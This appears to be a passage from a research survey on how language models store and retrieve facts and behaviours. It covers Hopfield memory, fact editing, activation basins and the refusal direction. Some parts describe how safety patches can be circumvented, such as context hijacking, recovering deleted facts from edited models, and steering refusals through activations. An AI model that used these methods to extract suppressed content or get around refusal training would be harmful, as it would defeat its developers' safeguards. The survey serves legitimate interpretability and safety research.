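The theorem covers models whose weights stay fixed during use. A patch that lowers α without reaching zero only lengthens the prompt guaranteed to elicit the behavior. A patch could also change β. The researchers estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model after training for good behavior than before, which hints that such training increases it. If this holds generally, as they conjecture, the training makes bad behavior rarer but each sentence of an attack more effective.

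### How close a rare error can be

The second argument that needs no memory theory is that, in high-dimensional spaces, even a small set of errors can lie close to most inputs.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this with an artificial task. They drew points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a neural network to tell which sphere a point came from. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when they searched for mistakes, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

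They then proved that this closeness follows from the geometry, whatever the network's design. If a model misclassifies a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest mistake within about 0.10 on average. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles that distance, to about 0.21. Patches that remove most of the errors may therefore leave the rest almost as easy to reach. On the sphere, Gilmer and colleagues add, nothing distinguishes an attacker's inputs from ordinary errors, so a patch could not work by recognizing signs of tampering.

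Other researchers have extended the result beyond this task. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives bounds that hold for any shape of boundary between classes and also covers images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

However, the argument works only if the error set is not too small, and the basin assumed for the 400-unit network is far too small. A random state is, on average, within about 23 flips of any set containing 1% of the network's states. The basin contains only one in 2⁶² of the states, and a random state is typically about 88 flips from its edge. An attacker starting from an unrelated cue would have to change 22% of the units, choosing ones that bring the state closer to the basin. The basin is therefore far from most inputs, even though it contains many cues.

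Real data also differ from points spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, about a fifth of the distance that geometry alone would have allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robustness on real images. Prompts resemble points on a sphere even less, since most random changes to a sentence produce nonsense.

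### Testing whether a patch changed the cue or the item

When a patched prompt no longer retrieves a behavior, the patch may have blocked that cue or weakened the behavior itself. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they study human forgetting. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as FRUIT–orange and FRUIT–banana, then practice recalling "orange" from FRUIT. Afterward they recall "banana" less often than comparable words from categories they didn't practice. Practice may have made "orange" come to mind so readily that it blocks "banana" whenever the cue is FRUIT, or it may have inhibited the memory of "banana" itself.

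In *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, Anderson and Spellman (1995) argued for inhibition using what psychologists now call an independent probe, a new cue with no link to the practiced words. For "banana", the new cue might be YELLOW. If the problem is specific to FRUIT, people should recall "banana" normally from YELLOW. If the memory itself is weaker, they should do worse with both cues.

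The same test works in the 400-unit network. A new random cue with 100 flipped units should still retrieve the memory if a developer has placed a patch with a radius of 40 around some other cue. It should fail if the developer has instead weakened the memory to 70% strength, which reduces its estimated reach to about 74 flips. A cue very close to the memory would not distinguish the two cases, because it would probably retrieve the memory in both.

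Results with people are less clear. Bäuml and Kliegl (2025), in *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting*, conclude that independent-probe studies generally support inhibition, though they think blocking also contributes. But Camp, Pecher and Schmidt, in *No retrieval-induced forgetting using item-specific independent cues*, found no retrieval-induced forgetting in four experiments. In *Less we forget*, people who had practiced some birds forgot others when the cue was BIRD, but not when it was more specific, such as "pet bird". This suggests that the memories were intact and the general cue failed to retrieve them.

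Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, closely repeated one of Anderson and Spellman's experiments with 67 students and found no effect with independent cues. They also didn't find the ordinary forgetting effect in that experiment, although they had found it in two others with the usual cues. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small effect, so they called the result an uninformative failure to replicate.

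In a related task, people try to suppress a memory deliberately. They learn pairs such as WAFFLE–MAPLE, and later see WAFFLE while trying to keep "maple" out of mind. Their recall is then tested with the original cue, WAFFLE, and an independent cue, TREE–M. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, tested 150 people online and found practically no forgetting with either cue. A larger study, *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, did find forgetting. In one of its experiments, people recalled 78% of suppressed words from the original cue, compared with 90% of words they had neither suppressed nor practiced. From the independent cue, they recalled 46% compared with 53%.

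In that experiment, however, recall from the independent cue was almost as low, at 47%, for words that people had practiced recalling. Failure with a new cue therefore does not prove that suppression weakened the item. Tests of patched language models need a similar control, such as a copy of the model given the same amount of training on an unrelated request. If new prompts fail equally often in both copies, the patch has probably not affected the stored item specifically.

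The new cue may also be less independent than it looks. *Are independent probes truly independent* (2009) found that people can silently use a word they studied earlier as an extra cue, even when it doesn't appear in the test. For example, someone who sees YELLOW may think of fruit first. Similarly, two very different prompts may produce nearly the same internal state in a language model. A patch on that shared state would make both prompts fail without changing the stored item. Researchers can at least compare the model's activations for the two prompts and start recall from an internal state that neither prompt produces.

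## How transformers store and recall facts

A transformer's attention and feed-forward layers perform calculations similar to those of a Hopfield network. Attention compares a query with a set of keys, much as a Hopfield network compares its state with stored patterns. A feed-forward layer can return a stored answer for a familiar input. Researchers have tested both analogies on simple facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because the answers are easy to check.

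### Attention as one Hopfield update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built a Hopfield network whose states and patterns are vectors of ordinary numbers instead of +1s and −1s. Let the stored patterns x₁, x₂, … be the columns of a matrix X, and let ξ be the current state. Apart from a constant, the energy is

E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ.

The first term is low when the state closely matches at least one pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The network moves toward lower energy with the update

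ξ(new) = X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns. A larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. If a state has dot products of 2, 1 and 1 with three patterns, the best match gets 58% of the weight at β = 1 and 99.5% at β = 6.

Attention performs the same calculation. A token's query corresponds to ξ, the keys are the stored patterns, and β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. The only addition is a final matrix that converts the average of the keys into an average of the values. Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that one update usually lands very close to a stored pattern if no other pattern is too similar to it. This matters because each layer of a transformer runs only once.

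The equivalence holds for the formula, but trained attention often does not retrieve a single item. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens each attention head in BERT, an early transformer, needed to reach 90% of its total weight. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of the tokens, so they were averaging over most of the text. Many heads in the middle layers concentrated on a small fraction of the tokens.

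Dehghani points out that attention matches the Hopfield update exactly only when the values are the same as the keys. Transformers learn keys and values separately, so the output is still a lookup, but it is no longer the next state in a descent on the same energy function.

A bigger limitation for stored facts is that attention searches only the prompt. In "The capital of France is", no token is a damaged copy of "Paris". A basin in attention would be a set of queries that all select the same earlier token, not a set of prompts that all retrieve the same fact.

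Attention still affects whether the model recalls the fact. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, paired factual prompts with prompts of the same length that called for a different answer. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, they ran the first prompt but replaced its attention keys, values or both with those from the second. Replacing both made every model give the second prompt's answer every time. Replacing only the values did so in at least half the cases. Replacing only the keys rarely produced the second prompt's answer, but the models gave the first prompt's correct answer only about 30 to 40% of the time.

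Dinh and colleagues compare this last result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the content is available but retrieval fails. The comparison is reasonable, though mismatched keys and values put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Still, the experiment shows that changing only the matching step can remove a fact from the model's answers without changing the weights that store it.

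### A feed-forward layer as a linear memory

The learned facts themselves must be in the weights, and much of the research has looked for them in the feed-forward layers. Let the key **k** be the vector that enters a layer's second matrix, W, and let **v** be the vector that W returns. If W behaves as a linear associative memory, it is a sum of stored pairs, as in the simplest version of attention:

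W = Σ **v** **k**ᵀ.

Suppose W stores two facts. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), with the value Paris, and the key for the Colosseum is (0.6, 0.8), with the value Rome. Let Paris and Rome be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the output. Multiplying W by the Eiffel Tower's key gives

1 × Paris + 0.6 × Rome.

The unwanted 0.6 is crosstalk, and it equals the dot product of the two keys. Paris has the higher score, so the model answers correctly.

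A different wording may produce a slightly different key, (x, y). Paris then scores x and Rome scores 0.6x + 0.8y, so Paris wins whenever x is greater than 2y, which is true for half of all directions in the plane. With the key (0.9, 0.44), Paris narrowly wins, 0.90 to 0.89. With the key (0.8, 0.6), Paris scores 0.80 and Rome scores 0.96, so the model outputs Rome.

This memory can retrieve one fact from many different prompts, including imperfect cues, even though it has no basin of attraction. The model applies the matrix only once, and for the key (0.9, 0.44) the output is an almost equal mixture of Paris and Rome. The error disappears only when the model picks the word with the highest score.

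A larger example shows how many cues might retrieve a fact. Suppose W stores 1,000 random pairs, with keys and values of 1,000 dimensions, and the model must choose one of the 1,000 stored answers. If a cue has an overlap of 0.3 with a stored key, the right answer scores about 0.3 and the best wrong answer typically scores about 0.15, so recall should almost always succeed. Only about one direction in 10²² is this close to a particular key. But every cue produces some answer, so on average one direction in 1,000 must retrieve any given fact. As in Hopfield's 30-unit network, the region of dependable recall contains only a tiny fraction of the cues that retrieve a fact. Most of the others have no recognizable connection to it.

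### Capacity and crosstalk

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that associative memories can store a number of associations roughly proportional to their number of parameters. They also trained linear memories and small feed-forward networks on ever larger sets of associations until accuracy fell below 99%. The largest set stored at that accuracy grew with the number of parameters, as the theory predicted.

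For a linear memory with a d-by-d matrix, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for random keys and values. Storing n associations requires

d² ≈ 2n ln n.

The reasoning resembles the signal and crosstalk calculation for a Hopfield network. If the right answer has a score of about 1, each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. The right answer scores higher only if √(2n ln n)/d is less than 1, which gives the formula.

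With d = 1,000, the linear memory's limit is about 46,000 associations, compared with 138 patterns in a Hopfield network of 1,000 units. But the tasks differ, because the Hopfield network must rebuild every unit of a pattern, while the linear memory only has to give the correct entry on a fixed list the highest score.

Adding up the pairs does not reach this limit. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum works once d² exceeds 8n ln n, which allows about 13,000 associations in the same matrix. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain why the best weights store more. With the plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some are much higher than necessary while others are too low. The best weights raise each right answer's score just above that of its strongest competitor. A memory filled this efficiently should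 tolerate imperfect cues poorly, because a small loss of signal is enough for a wrong answer to score higher. Storing more facts this way should therefore leave fewer inputs that reliably retrieve each one.

Real keys are not random. In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between keys at the second feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The keys of randomly chosen tokens were fairly close to perpendicular, so they should interfere little. The keys for the subjects of facts, such as the names of people and places, were much further from perpendicular. Crosstalk is therefore likely to be worst among facts, where researchers most want to change one item without affecting the others.

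Nichani and colleagues also studied a complete one-layer transformer. Its prompts contained a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. They proved that the transformer could store all the answers in either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer, as long as that part was large enough. Two models that give the same answers could therefore store them in different places and need different fixes.

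### How the rest of the prompt changes recall

A prompt usually contains more than the question, and the extra text can change which stored answer the model recalls. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it answered "Paris". When they added a sentence before the prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, it answered "Chicago". They call this context hijacking. The added sentence is true and should not confuse a human reader, but it brings "Chicago" into the cue.

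Other models took more prompting to give the wrong answer. A version of Gemma 2B trained to follow instructions did so after a further remark that the Chicago River is in Chicago, and LLaMA 7B did so after eight repetitions of the sentence about the tower.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the effect on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true and a false answer. They put "Do not think of" and the false answer before each prompt, up to five times, and measured how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. The first addition clearly raised this proportion, and each repetition raised it further. Factually correct sentences, such as one denying that two places are twin cities, had a similar effect.

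Jiang and colleagues could also shift the answer toward "French" by mentioning "France", which suggests that related words act as partial cues and that the models were not just repeating a recent word. They then built an artificial task in which the prompt contained several words related to the answer but never the answer itself. A one-layer transformer learned to gather these clues with attention and find the answer with a trained matrix. The language models in these tests are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results do show that a short addition can make a successful prompt fail without changing the question's meaning or the stored fact.

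Helpful context can do the opposite. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, propose an associative memory in which the context favors some memories before the question selects one of them. Let Δ(question) be the amount by which the right memory beats its closest competitor when the model sees only the question. Let Δ(context) be the additional advantage from the context, and λ the strength of the context's influence. The right memory is then retrieved with probability at least 1 − ε if

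Δ(question) + λΔ(context) ≥ (1/β) ln[(1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε],

where N is the number of memories. For 128,000 memories, a required probability of 90% and β = 1, the total advantage must be about 14. If the question provides 10, the context has to provide the other 4. A question that fails on its own can therefore succeed after a suitable introduction.

They tested a simplified version in Llama 3 8B. They ran the model on questions with and without a few worked examples, averaged the difference between the resulting activations to get a single "context vector", and added this vector to the activation from a question without examples. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, adding the vector gave the right answer up to about 86% of the time, compared with about 95% when the model read the examples normally.

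With factual questions such as the capital of France, a context vector from correct examples strengthened the right answer, and one from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability toward other answers. The "memories" were the words in the model's vocabulary, so the experiment shows how context helps select an output more than how the model stores a fact. It also included only single-token answers. Still, it suggests that whether a question retrieves an answer depends on the context that accompanies it.

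### Facts learned in one format or in many

The number of wordings that retrieve a fact may depend on how the model learned it. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, facts it could not have already known. They made up 1,600 entities with names such as E000000, gave each a five-digit code, and taught the model the codes by training adapters, which are small additions to weights that otherwise stay fixed.

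Liang and colleagues trained the model either on examples that all used the same sentence format or on examples in 53 formats, some of which used synonyms for "code" or opened with an irrelevant sentence. They also varied which part of the model they trained. They then asked the model for the codes it was trained on and tested whether it could still read a code given in the prompt.

| Part trained | One format: recall in that format | One format: recall in other formats | One format: reading the prompt | 53 formats: recall in any format | 53 formats: reading the prompt |
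|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries and keys | 100% | about 0% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Attention values | 100% | about 0% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | about 0% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | about 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

After training in one format, the model had learned every code but could produce the codes only in response to that format. Someone who tried hundreds of other wordings would have concluded that the model had not learned them. After training in 53 formats, the versions with trained feed-forward layers recalled every code in any of the tested wordings. The stored facts were the same both times, so the training determined how many wordings could retrieve them.

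This matters for suppression because a fact that appeared in one fixed form during training, such as a serial number in a single document, may have very few routes, and blocking them could be practical. A fact that appeared in thousands of different sentences probably has far more. Liang and colleagues used one small model and arbitrary codes, so the difference could be much smaller for ordinary facts. All the training also went from the entity to the code, so even the 53 formats covered only one kind of question.

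The model with trained feed-forward layers had wider recall, but it ignored codes supplied in the prompt, even though copying them would have been enough. When the prompt's code differed from the learned one, the model produced the learned code's first digit about 77% of the time. Its accuracy on the learned code fell to nearly chance by the fifth digit, so the output was often a mixture that matched neither code. The model's confidence stayed about the same throughout. A model trained in one format output the prompt's code instead.

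The adapted models also produced codes for entities that were not in the training set, whereas the original model declined to answer. These made-up codes matched real codes from the training set 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict, but only about 16% of the matches belonged to the stored entity with the most similar activation. A plausible code therefore doesn't prove that the model stored one for that entity, just as gpt-oss-120b's fluent recommendations of doctors did not show that it had stored facts about any. Liang and colleagues explain their results with basins of attraction in the model's activations, but the difference between one format and many does not depend on that explanation.

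### Editing one fact

If W is a sum of stored pairs, someone who knows the right key should be able to change a single pair. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, called ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor runs the model on several texts that mention the tower and averages the activations to get its key, **k***. The editor then searches for a value, **v***, that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix to

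W′ = W + (**v*** − W**k***) **u**ᵀ, with **u** = C⁻¹**k*** / (**k***ᵀC⁻¹**k***).

The matrix C is the sum of **kk**ᵀ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. Dividing by C makes the change affect common keys less. With this formula, W′ turns **k*** into exactly **v***. The added term is called rank-one because it is the product of two vectors.

In the two-fact example, **u** is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the Colosseum's key is zero, so that key still retrieves Rome. The reworded question with the key (0.9, 0.44) gets 57% of the full change, which lowers Paris from 0.90 to 0.33 and raises Rome from 0.89 to 1.12. The edit therefore covers this wording too, although it wasn't patched directly. As a side effect, the key (0, 1), which used to retrieve Rome, now retrieves Paris, because its dot product with **u** is negative and this reverses the change. Such side effects are easier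 to avoid with thousands of dimensions, but the similar keys that Gupta and colleagues found for real subjects make them more likely.

Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, calculating each edit from one wording of the fact. When they tested the edits on paraphrased prompts from CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in about 96% of cases. This is strong evidence against the idea that a fix must deal with each wording separately, but the measure is lenient because it only compares two answers and does not require the model to produce the new one.

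A question can also reverse the fact, for example by asking for a famous tower in Paris. The cue is then the city, so the model computes a different key and the edit may have no effect. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models recalled new facts well in the direction of the edit and very poorly in the other.

**Several steps.** A third way is to ask which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. A consistent model would now say the Tiber. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested such questions in *MQuAKE*. After ROME edits, the language model GPT-J stated most of the new facts correctly when asked directly, but answered fewer than 10% of these questions consistently with them. Before the edits, it answered over 40% of the corresponding questions about the original facts correctly. One possible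 reason is that the model also learned a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and the Seine, which an edit to the tower's city leaves in place.

The old answer can also be recovered more directly. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and related methods to remove facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They looked for the old answer among the words that ranked highly in the model's intermediate layers, and they also asked the question in many automatically generated rewordings. Their best attack succeeded 38% of the time, where success meant that the old answer appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates. This criterion suits an attacker who can check several guesses. In the terms used here, the edit had suppressed the recovered facts without erasing them.

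### Recall in one direction

Facts learned through training, not just edited ones, can also fail in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on invented statements that linked a name to a description, such as the title of a fictional work. Given the name, the models could produce the description. Given the description and asked for the name, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

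The same researchers tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It named a given celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named a given parent's celebrity child only 33% of the time. People write about Tom Cruise's mother mostly in texts about Tom Cruise, so the imbalance may reflect GPT-4's training data. The experiment with invented facts rules out that explanation, because the researchers controlled every sentence. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recall, not logic.

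A Hopfield network would not have this problem. Suppose half of its units represent the tower and the other half the city. A cue with the correct tower and random values for the city has an overlap of about 0.5 with the whole pattern, which is more than the 0.44 from which Dehghani's network recovered its memory. The city would work equally well as a cue if only one stored pattern contained it. Recall works both ways because the couplings are symmetric, meaning that each tower unit influences a city unit as strongly as that city unit influences it.

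The pair **v****k**ᵀ in a feed-forward layer lacks this symmetry. It maps the tower's key to the city's value, but the city's own key need not resemble that value, and the pair does not map the city back to the tower. A model can learn the reverse direction from sentences that mention the city first, but it stores this as a second association, which would remain intact if the first were suppressed. A count of routes to "the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" therefore covers at least two separately stored items, and testing only one direction can miss half of them.

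### One fact, several pathways

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject of a prompt until the model could no longer give the right answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time. The answer came back mostly when they restored activations in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. These results seemed to show that the fact was stored there and that this was why the edit worked.

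Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect. Across many facts, they found almost no relationship between the tracing effect and the success of an edit. Success depended heavily on which layer they edited, but once they knew the layer, the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to their ability to predict it. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had shown no sign of the fact.

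This weakens the evidence that a fact is stored in a particular feed-forward layer. The edit formula guarantees that the chosen matrix will produce the new output, whatever the matrix contained before. If the new signal is strong enough, it can outweigh an old answer that other layers still contribute, so an edit can succeed even when the fact is stored elsewhere. This would also explain why deleted answers can be recovered from intermediate layers.

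Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) reported this kind of distributed recall in *Summing Up the Facts*. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they traced which parts of the model raised the score of "Italy". Some attention heads responded to the subject and raised words associated with the Colosseum, whether or not they were countries. Others responded to the relation and raised the names of many countries. A third group combined both kinds of information, and the feed-forward layers also contributed. Usually no single contribution was enough, but several raised the score of "Italy" and together made it the model's answer.

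As a made-up example, suppose the subject adds 3 points to Italy and 3 to Rome, while the relation adds 2 to every country. Italy has 5 points, Rome has 3 and France has 2. If a developer removes two thirds of the subject's contribution to Italy, Italy still has 3 points, level with Rome and ahead of France, so a little extra support from the prompt would make it the top answer again. Removing the whole contribution would leave Italy level with France, and a hint about pasta might then put Italy ahead of France without the model retrieving anything about the Colosseum.

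Additive recall makes suppression harder because a fix in one place can leave enough of the answer elsewhere for a favorable prompt to restore it, much as correct examples strengthened the right answer in Llama 3. But it also makes suppression easier, because the developer does not have to remove every trace of the answer to stop ordinary questions from retrieving it. The developer only has to push the answer's total support below that of a competing answer, by a margin larger than the support other prompts can add. Testing only the original question does not show how large that margin is.

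## Regions of attraction inside language models

The argument about routes depends partly on whether basins exist, although many prompts can retrieve the same fact without one. If a model's layers pull nearby activations together, then any prompt whose activation falls in the right region will produce the same behavior, including prompts nobody has tried. If the layers don't do this, we can infer much less about similar prompts from one successful prompt.

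To test for basins, a researcher changes an activation at an early layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and measures how much the output changes.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, started with pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". Let A and B be the activations of the last token after the first layer. The researchers replaced A with a mixture of the two, moved the mixture gradually from A to B, and measured

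d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F stands for the rest of the model and α runs from 0 to 1. If the model responded evenly to the change, d would rise in a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, it instead stayed nearly flat, jumped, and flattened out again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Janiak and colleagues interpret them as two stable regions with a sharp boundary between them.

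They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In models with random weights, the lines were almost straight. The jump became steeper as training progressed, and it was steeper in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. The regions therefore come from training rather than from the transformer architecture alone.

It is less clear that the regions correspond to meanings. Prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both lie in one region. But among the book passages, the pairs with the gentlest changes ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common. After one layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly the token, so these regions may correspond to words more than to meanings. The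 researchers saw similar plateaus in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the effect in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. The mixtures were evenly spaced at first but bunched up around the two original activations as they passed through the layers. Holding the output of every attention block constant hardly changed the plateaus, but doing the same to the feed-forward blocks removed them. This gradual bunching resembles recall in a Hopfield network, although each transformer layer applies different weights.

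### Recovery after displacement

Moving an activation toward another real one tests only a single path. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B to a grid of positions and followed them through the next layers. The grid used two dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation between activations as possible. Activations displaced in the middle of the model tended to return toward their usual trajectory. Those displaced at the first layer often ended up far from it, and those displaced near the last layer recovered even less because almost no layers were left to correct them.

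The test has two weaknesses. To place an activation on the grid, the researchers set two coordinates and replaced everything else with an average over many texts. That removed most of what the activation encoded about its own sentence, so a return to the usual path in the two plotted dimensions doesn't show that the content came back. The model could also still read the undisturbed earlier tokens through attention, so some of the recovery may have come from the prompt rather than a basin. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not reveal how a model responds to subtler changes.

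### Which disturbances survive

Recall in a Hopfield network has to remove crosstalk without removing the memory, and language models may have the same problem. Many researchers believe that a model represents more features, such as gender or the French language, than its activations have dimensions, an idea called superposition. In that case, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature leaks slightly into others. A model that computes with these features needs to suppress the leakage while preserving the features. A model that does this should respond more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to a comparable push along a mixture of two.

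Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation toward a chosen direction at an early layer, keeping its length constant, until the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of both. Let s₁ and s₂ be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and let x and y be the two components of a mixed push that just reaches the threshold. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

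(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, a push that mixes directions must be larger than a push along a single direction to have the same effect. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be about 6% larger at p = 2.4, and 41% larger as p approaches infinity.

The candidate feature directions came from matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions had an average p of 2.42, and the average also exceeded 2 in five other models from different developers. Random directions gave 2.03. A stricter control, which used differences between randomly paired texts, gave 2.05. When the researchers gradually rotated the candidate directions toward random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

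The strict control matters because an earlier result of this kind is in doubt. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, reported that pushing an activation toward another real activation affected GPT-2 more than pushing it in a random direction. One of them later added a note that a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

The 6% effect is small but may be an underestimate. In an artificial network whose true features were known, p was 3 to 3.4 along those features and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might arise because the layers return disturbed activations to a lower-dimensional surface where activations from ordinary text lie, rather than because they correct errors in individual features.

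If the effect is real, a rewording that shifts an activation in an arbitrary direction may barely change the model's behavior, while a shift of the same size along a feature that controls the behavior changes it.

### Barriers between natural activations

The most detailed evidence for basins comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with a circular probe. Starting from a natural activation **x**, meaning one that real text produces, they drew a circle through it around the origin:

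γ(θ) = ‖**x**‖ (**x̂** cos θ + **u** sin θ).

Here **x̂** is the direction of **x**, and **u** is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The probe is at the natural activation when θ = 0, perpendicular to it at 90°, and at its exact opposite at 180°. Every point on the circle has the same length, whereas a straight line eventually reaches activations so long that a layer barely alters them.

The researchers ran the whole circle through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers keep neighboring points relatively close together where this speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. Natural activations lay in low-speed valleys, with peaks about 90° to either side. In some experiments, the researchers also removed all the surrounding text except the start-of-sequence marker, so the model could not use the prompt to correct an activation.

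A valley alone is weak evidence, because the same shape might appear around any vector with roughly the right statistics. Finlayson and colleagues therefore made three kinds of synthetic activations:

- random directions with realistic lengths
- shuffled activations, in which each coordinate came from a different natural activation
- Gaussian activations, drawn from a bell-curve distribution with the same averages and correlations as natural ones

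The researchers drew a circle through two activations and ran it through several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed usually rose to a barrier, so each had its own valley. Two synthetic activations, whether shuffled or Gaussian, generally shared one valley. Barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Speed near a single activation did not distinguish natural from synthetic ones. The Gaussian activations matched the natural ones in their averages and correlations, so those statistics can't explain the barriers.

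An earlier experiment supported the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from features that an interpretability tool had extracted. They found no plateaus around these synthetic activations like those around real ones.

Finlayson and colleagues also compared the length of each activation before and after a block of layers. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones often shrank. An activation shrinks only if the layers add a vector that points against it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the natural rate, which suggests that the model had moved them into more ordinary regions. At the best layer of each model, the change in length separated natural from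 Gaussian activations with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, but at some early and late layers it did little better than guessing.

These valleys meet a weaker definition than Hopfield's basins. Low speed means only that the layers spread points apart less than they do elsewhere on the circle, so the points in a valley need not converge. The forum post *There are walls in language models* makes a similar distinction for Gemma 3 27B. It reports that different types of response have separate clusters of activations, and that behavior changes abruptly when an activation crosses from one cluster to another, but it calls the clusters "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors".

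### The refusal direction and two basins

To connect basins with suppression, researchers need to know where refusal appears in the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

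**r** = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

Adding the direction **r** to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, and researchers have since used the same method to find directions for personas.

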